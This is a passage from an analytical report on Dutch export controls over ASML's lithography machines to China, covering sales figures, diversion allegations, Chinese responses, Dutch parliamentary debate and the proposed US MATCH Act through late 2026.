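| 2023 | 29% | 26.3% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36.1% |
| 2025 | 33% | 29.1% |
| 2026 (expected) | – | about 20% |

The system figures come from TrendForce for 2022 and 2023, Counterpoint Research for 2024, and ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* for 2025. TechPowerUp quotes the 2023 share of total sales from ASML's annual report, and ASML's latest annual report gives the 2024 and 2025 shares. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) gives the company's estimate for 2026.

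China's share of ASML's system sales roughly doubled in 2023, the year the Dutch controls began, and reached 46 percent in the third quarter. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, attributed the rise to a backlog of Chinese orders. In the previous two years, Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they had ordered because worldwide demand exceeded supply. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML filled Chinese orders for machines that make less advanced chips.

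The backlog explains when ASML delivered the machines, but not why Chinese companies had ordered so many. Roger Dassen linked the strong sales of 2023 to orders from the end of 2022, according to TrendForce. The United States had just introduced its October rules and was pressing the Dutch to follow, so some buyers may well have ordered early to get ahead of new limits. Chinese spending on all kinds of chipmaking equipment reached a record $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024). That spending is consistent with both this explanation and a state-backed building boom.

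In October 2025, ASML's Dassen ruled out stockpiling by the company's customers because the machines were "actually in a chips factory", according to Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge*. A year later, IO+ reported that CXMT and YMTC, China's main makers of memory chips, had stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Both accounts could be right, because a company can install machines in a factory well before it needs their full capacity. If the three-year figure is right, a ban on new sales would have little effect on those two companies until the end of the decade.

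The total number of DUV machines in China is uncertain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), drawing on the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and are thought to be running more than 300. Both figures look low if they include every type of DUV machine. ASML's system sales to China totalled about €17 billion in 2024 and 2025, and it sold 653 DUV machines worldwide in those years. The estimates may cover only immersion machines.

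The expected drop in China's share to about 20 percent in 2026 partly reflects growth elsewhere. Demand for AI chips raised ASML's sales to a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. In July 2025 it expected China to provide about 25 percent of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026), but the actual share was higher on either measure. The 2026 estimate is more reliable because ASML gave it in mid-October, after three quarters of the year had passed.

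### Diversion and the EUV allegation

In March 2023 Eppink asked Schreinemacher how she would prevent Chinese companies from obtaining the machines through other countries. She replied in April that officials consider this risk when they assess a licence application and can refuse it if they have reasonable doubts (Eppink and Schreinemacher). She also argued that the machines are somewhat hard to divert because they are so large and complex, and place such demands on a building, that a buyer cannot simply install one elsewhere. Staff from the Netherlands always have to help set up and maintain the machines, she said, and that help also needs a licence.

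Her argument is fairly convincing for complete machines of the newest types. It is weaker for spare parts, which are far easier to move. It also does not address the possibility that a Chinese company could buy a 1980i to make older kinds of chip and later use it for advanced ones, without moving it. In November 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked ASML and four other manufacturers for details of their sales to China, to understand how the equipment contributed to the Chinese chip industry. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister president* (2024), Klever said it was up to ASML how to answer.

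The most serious allegation is that an EUV machine could be operating in China. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML executives that Washington believed this. ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component or equipment specially designed for one. The company also pointed out that an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing, so it thought it close to impossible for anyone to move one unnoticed, let alone run it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

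Anonymous US officials claimed to have indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and had exported EUV-related equipment. They refused to show Bloomberg any evidence, saying it was too sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer Bloomberg's questions. ASML denied making such shipments, which does not rule out a resale by someone else. But ASML makes few EUV machines and its engineers visit them regularly, so a missing one should be easy to notice. Without public evidence, the allegation remains unproven and rather unlikely.

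### Advanced chips from older machines

In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released its Mate 60 phone, which contained a 7 nm-class processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Lim, some industry analysts thought SMIC had made it with a DUV machine. This is very likely, since China could not buy EUV machines and TSMC and Intel had already shown that DUV was enough for this class of chip. Wccftech states as fact that older DUV machines allowed SMIC to make 7 nm chips.

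The phone went on sale before the Dutch order took effect, so SMIC had made its processor on machines that needed no Dutch licence at the time. The processor is good evidence that limits on EUV alone had not stopped China from making 7 nm-class chips. Critics of export controls could easily misread it as evidence that the DUV controls failed.

IO+ reports that Chinese engineers make Huawei's Ascend AI chips on DUV machines by exposing wafers several times, at higher cost and with lower yields. It doesn't give the number of wafers or the percentage of chips that work (the yield). Both are needed to estimate output, which is the number of wafers multiplied by the chips on each wafer and the yield. A factory that raised its yield from 30 to 60 percent would double its output without buying more machines. The number of Ascend chips produced is therefore not enough to establish whether new equipment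 is reaching China or whether the Dutch controls are working.

The effect of the Dutch controls is harder to isolate because American rules restricted American equipment almost a year before the Dutch order, and later also restricted sales of the 1970i and 1980i to advanced logic factories. Laurens Dassen argued in his questions to Klever that Chinese companies could make advanced chips on older ASML machines only with very advanced American etching equipment, which removes material from the wafer after printing. Klever did not comment on that claim. If Dassen was right, losing American equipment may have held back Chinese factories as much as losing ASML's newest machines.

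The first version of the Dutch order also left Chinese chipmakers a close substitute for the NXT:2000i. The 1980i aligns patterns almost as accurately and needed no Dutch licence until September 2024. Factories that could no longer buy the NXT:2000i probably had lower yields or slower production, but the difference may have been modest. A larger effect would have to come from the later extensions of the order or from limits on servicing, and it would take time to appear because many factories had bought machines in advance.

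Chinese lithography machines had not replaced ASML's by late 2026. SMEE was reportedly working on alternatives in 2024, and heise's *Lithography systems* describes gradual progress by Chinese companies. ASML still expected to earn about a fifth of its 2026 sales in China, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that the construction of new Chinese factories should support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang. These sales show that Chinese chipmakers still want ASML's machines, but they are a poor measure of how good Chinese machines have become, because a company that fears a ban has reason to buy proven foreign equipment while it waits for a domestic supplier to catch up.

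Huawei's production method is the best, though indirect, clue to whether China had usable EUV machines. If Huawei still relied on multiple DUV exposures for its most important AI chips in October 2026, Chinese factories probably had no EUV machine, imported or home-made, ready for mass production. A laboratory prototype could still have existed.

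## China's response and the Dutch debate over security and trade

Chinese companies kept buying from ASML while their government protested the Dutch controls. The protests began before the controls had a legal text, and in several of them Beijing blamed the United States at least as much as the Netherlands.

### Warnings and countermeasures

On 20 March 2023, twelve days after Schreinemacher announced the controls, Het Financieele Dagblad published a warning to the cabinet from the Chinese ambassador, Tan Jian, under a headline that called the plan an "ASML boycott". A parliamentary committee asked for a response, which Schreinemacher (2023) gave on 21 April in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*. She mildly rebuked Tan, writing that his statements were his own responsibility and that the cabinet valued respectful communication between countries.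 She also noted that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021, and promised to keep explaining the measures to Chinese officials. Talks with China about the measures were already under way. She did not say what the cabinet would do if China retaliated.

China did not bring a case against the Netherlands at the World Trade Organization (WTO). It had opened one against the United States in December 2022 over the American chip rules, and in April 2023 it asked WTO members to scrutinise the understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. A formal complaint would have been difficult then because the understanding was unpublished and the Netherlands had not yet issued its order. WTO law also lets governments restrict trade to protect essential security interests.

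China announced its first countermeasure on 3 July 2023, ten days after Schreinemacher issued the order. From 1 August, exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment, would need a licence. China produced nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its germanium. Like the Dutch government, it cited national security and named no target country. The timing suggests that the Dutch order played some part, but the main target was probably the United States. In December 2024, a day after the United States widened its chip rules again, China banned exports of both metals to the United States but not to the Netherlands.

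President Xi Jinping told Rutte in Beijing on 27 March 2024 that no force could stop China's technological progress and that artificial barriers would lead only to division and confrontation. His commerce minister, Wang Wentao, asked the Dutch to let companies honour their contracts for lithography machines. Rutte replied that Dutch measures never target a particular country.

On 4 September 2024, Het Financieele Dagblad reported that the Chinese government was threatening to shut ASML out of its market. Two members of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA asked the cabinet whether it had heard this through official channels. Klever answered in *Vragen van de leden Hirsch en Thijssen (beiden GroenLinks-PvdA)* (Hirsch, Thijssen and Klever, 2024) that she could not discuss confidential diplomatic talks and did not want to speculate about the consequences. The threat therefore remains unconfirmed.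 Carrying out the threat would have cut Chinese chipmakers off from by far their largest supplier of immersion machines, and ASML was still selling to them two years later.

The Dutch government extended its export controls to ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines on 6 September. Two days later, China's commerce ministry said it was dissatisfied, accused the United States of coercing other countries and urged the Netherlands not to abuse export controls. It announced no countermeasure.

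China acted much more directly against Dutch interests in October 2025, when it blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen. Carmakers faced shortages within weeks (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). But the dispute concerned the Dutch government's intervention in Nexperia's management and was unrelated to licences for lithography machines.

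### Control, restriction and independence

On 4 October 2024 Klever answered three sets of parliamentary questions about ASML. In one set, two members of the VVD, a right-wing liberal party in the governing coalition, asked her to confirm that the government wanted to limit ASML's exports to China. Her answer begins with "No" (Kamminga, Martens-America and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)*). She wrote that the rule controls exports but does not restrict them, because companies can still apply for a licence, and that it applies to products, not to particular companies.

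The order does impose a licence requirement rather than a ban, but that does not show how the government applies it. ASML had told Chinese customers not to expect licences for its best immersion machines after 2023, so for them the difference was small. The VVD members also asked how many licences for spare parts were in force for machines in China, and how many would expire that year. Klever replied that the cabinet does not comment on individual licences for specific destinations, although they had asked only for totals. Without such figures, parliament cannot check whether the government restricts exports in practice.

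Klever also claimed that the Netherlands makes its own decisions. Laurens Dassen of Volt asked whether she had negotiated over the extension, and whether the Americans had promised anything in return for closing an important market to ASML. Klever declined to discuss talks with foreign partners, but said that the cabinet shared their concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chipmaking equipment (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). Hirsch and colleagues record a similar answer when the question was whether American companies stood to gain financially.

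Critics have good reason to say that the Dutch followed the United States. The controls came after years of American pressure, and the 2025 additions used the same technical thresholds as the American list. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, describes the Dutch as mostly giving way. The cabinet's best reply is that two allies can reach the same view of a risk, and that the Dutch government still decided each licence. ASML's continued servicing in China suggests that Dutch control over licences made a difference. The United States probably had a large influence on what the Dutch controlled and when, but less on how they treated individual applications.

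### Delay and Chinese self-sufficiency

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned in January 2023 that export limits encourage China to build its own machines. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, repeated the argument in October 2026, according to *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try a worse domestic machine. If it can't, a domestic supplier such as SMEE gains customers, income and experience keeping machines running in a working factory.

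Supporters of the controls argue that delaying China is worthwhile even if it eventually catches up, because each year in which its armed forces have fewer or worse chips is a gain. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that being a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The controls may have sped up China's effort to build its own chip industry, but that effort began long before the Dutch order. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and the Dutch cabinet put the fund's size at $95 billion in a letter of May 2025 (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Economische Zaken, van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025)).

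The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the controls speed up China's development of its own machines, and whether the harm to Chinese chipmakers in the meantime outweighs that. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of either. ASML has a commercial interest in opposing the controls, although that does not make its argument wrong. Its argument is weakest for EUV machines, which are extremely hard to copy. It is stronger for older DUV machines, which Chinese suppliers could replace sooner and which far more factories use.

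### Bargaining power and predictable rules

Laurens Dassen argued that lithography is one of the few technologies, perhaps the only one, for which China depends on Europe. In his view, if Europe withholds it and China learns to make its own, Europe loses leverage it could have used to gain access to the many technologies in which China is ahead. The GroenLinks-PvdA members similarly asked whether Europe should keep a strong position in chips to counterbalance China's position in rare earths.

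Klever took note of Dassen's view but did not say whether the Netherlands should use ASML's position as leverage. One legal difficulty is that the Dutch order rests on public security, and trading licences for commercial concessions would weaken that justification. Yet the cabinet later adopted part of Dassen's reasoning. Its letter of May 2025 called for more "control points", parts of the chip supply chain in which the Netherlands or Europe leads the world, to create mutual dependence. Its main example was ASML's expertise.

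Dassen also questioned whether the American demands had been about security at all. He wrote that after the United States pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports, American companies could keep selling China the etching equipment it needed for advanced chips. He said Washington restricted those sales only in October 2022, after Dutch companies had pressed for equal treatment. Klever would not say whether she had raised this with the Americans, and replied that effective measures and a level playing field both mattered.

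If Dassen's account is right, it casts doubt on American motives between 2019 and 2022. It is a weaker objection to the later Dutch rules, because by 2024 American toolmakers faced tighter limits than ASML in some respects, especially on servicing. The cabinet has accepted his technical premise. In the Tweede Kamer letter, it justified the 2024 and 2025 extensions by saying that buyers could combine Dutch equipment with technology from elsewhere to make advanced chips, without naming China or any other country.

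The VVD members were more concerned with predictability and asked how further measures fitted with the stable, long-term policy that businesses wanted. Klever replied that the ministry defines controlled products as precisely as possible and consults companies beforehand, but also continuously monitors security risks and can change the rules when technology changes. Companies can therefore tell whether a machine needs a licence today, but not whether it will need one next year. ASML had one day's notice of the 2024 extension. Longer notice would have helped it plan, but would also have given Chinese buyers time to order more machines before the deadline.

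### Project Beethoven

In early 2024 ASML complained repeatedly that shortages of skilled staff, housing, transport and electricity were making it hard to grow in the Netherlands. The cabinet responded with a package called project Beethoven. Ministerie van EZK's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), a letter to the company dated 28 March, sets out spending of €2.51 billion up to 2030, with €1.73 billion from the national government and €778 million from the region and industry. In return, the ministers expressed the "hope and expectation" that ASML would expand in the Netherlands and keep its headquarters there.

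To support companies' growth, the Beethoven project contributes to 62,000 homes around Eindhoven and to better roads and public transport to sites including ASML's campus, according to the cabinet's letter of May 2025. Of the total funding, €450 million is for training, because the industry expects to need another 38,000 technically trained people by 2030. The cabinet said that Beethoven did not include investment in innovation, for which it was preparing other programmes.

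In the 2024 letter, the government promised to do its utmost to secure an international level playing field when it considered measures such as export controls on chipmaking equipment. It also set up talks with ASML every two weeks for working-level officials, every month for senior officials and every three months for ministers. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, then responsible for foreign trade, was one of the three signatories. The government did not use the letter to offer ASML compensation for lost sales or promise it licences. The talks gave the company unusually good access to the people who write the rules, but the government still extended the controls less than six months later.

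### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 American lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. According to Stanciuc, the bill would give allied governments, mainly those of the Netherlands and Japan, 150 days to restrict their companies' sales to Chinese chipmakers and servicing in China as strictly as the United States does. If they missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on their companies. The bill would therefore make the Dutch exemption from the American rules of December 2024 depend on whether the Netherlands matched American policy.

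The bill's Senate sponsors include the Republicans Jim Risch and Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim. They said it would level the playing field for American technology companies, which American law bars from business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can still do. Ricketts argues that keeping advanced equipment out of China is necessary to hold back its domestic chip industry, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The sponsors have a point, since an American restriction achieves little if a Chinese factory can buy a similar machine from an ally. But their argument is less relevant to immersion lithography, because no American company makes the machines.

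Estimates of the possible damage to ASML vary. IO+ estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. JPMorgan, cited by 葉, expected the proposed controls to reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by about 10 percent. That is half of China's expected share of sales in 2026, so the bank presumably assumed ASML would keep some Chinese business or find other buyers.

The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. As a D66 member of parliament in December 2022, he was one of the two who asked the cabinet about the reported deal with the Americans. He now said export control works best "when countries cooperate out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). He also said the decision belonged to the Netherlands and concerned the core of the Dutch economy and its earning capacity.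 Klever had avoided such economic arguments when she defended the Dutch rules in 2024.

On 23 June, during the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce dependence on China. The United States had launched it in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia were already members. The Dutch had attended the launch but waited to join until the European Commission did, also on 23 June. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped to show Congress that it was a reliable partner and that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. The bill had already passed a committee by then, and joining Pax Silica did not stop it.

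Support for the US MATCH bill grew in the autumn, after press reports of suspected Chinese spying connected to the American chip designer Nvidia. Congressional negotiators then planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 25 November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that his government was focused on making sure the MATCH bill "will not be passed" (The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026)).

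Sjoerdsma told parliament the next day that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. His first priority was to get the act removed from the defence bill, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported (*Roundup*, 2026). If Congress adopted it anyway, he would ask the US administration not to enforce it. On 27 November ten members of parliament submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has since said that allies should agree on export controls through consultation. According to an unnamed European official, the White House told the EU only that the bill was Congress's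 own initiative.

In Washington, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle to attaching the MATCH Act to the defence bill on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he had signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he approved three bills, including the MATCH Act, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed all three. As of 5 December, there was no report that Congress had published the final text or voted on it, and the bills could still be removed. The year before, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to remove a different chip bill from the defence package.

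Negotiators had also softened the section on servicing. Faisal reports that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier versions banned the work outright. This resembles the Dutch system, in which officials decide each application, but the officials would be in Washington. Sjoerdsma objected to American control over Dutch exports, whether through a ban or a licence. His plan to ask for non-enforcement would depend on the final wording, because the bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to act once the 150 days had passed.
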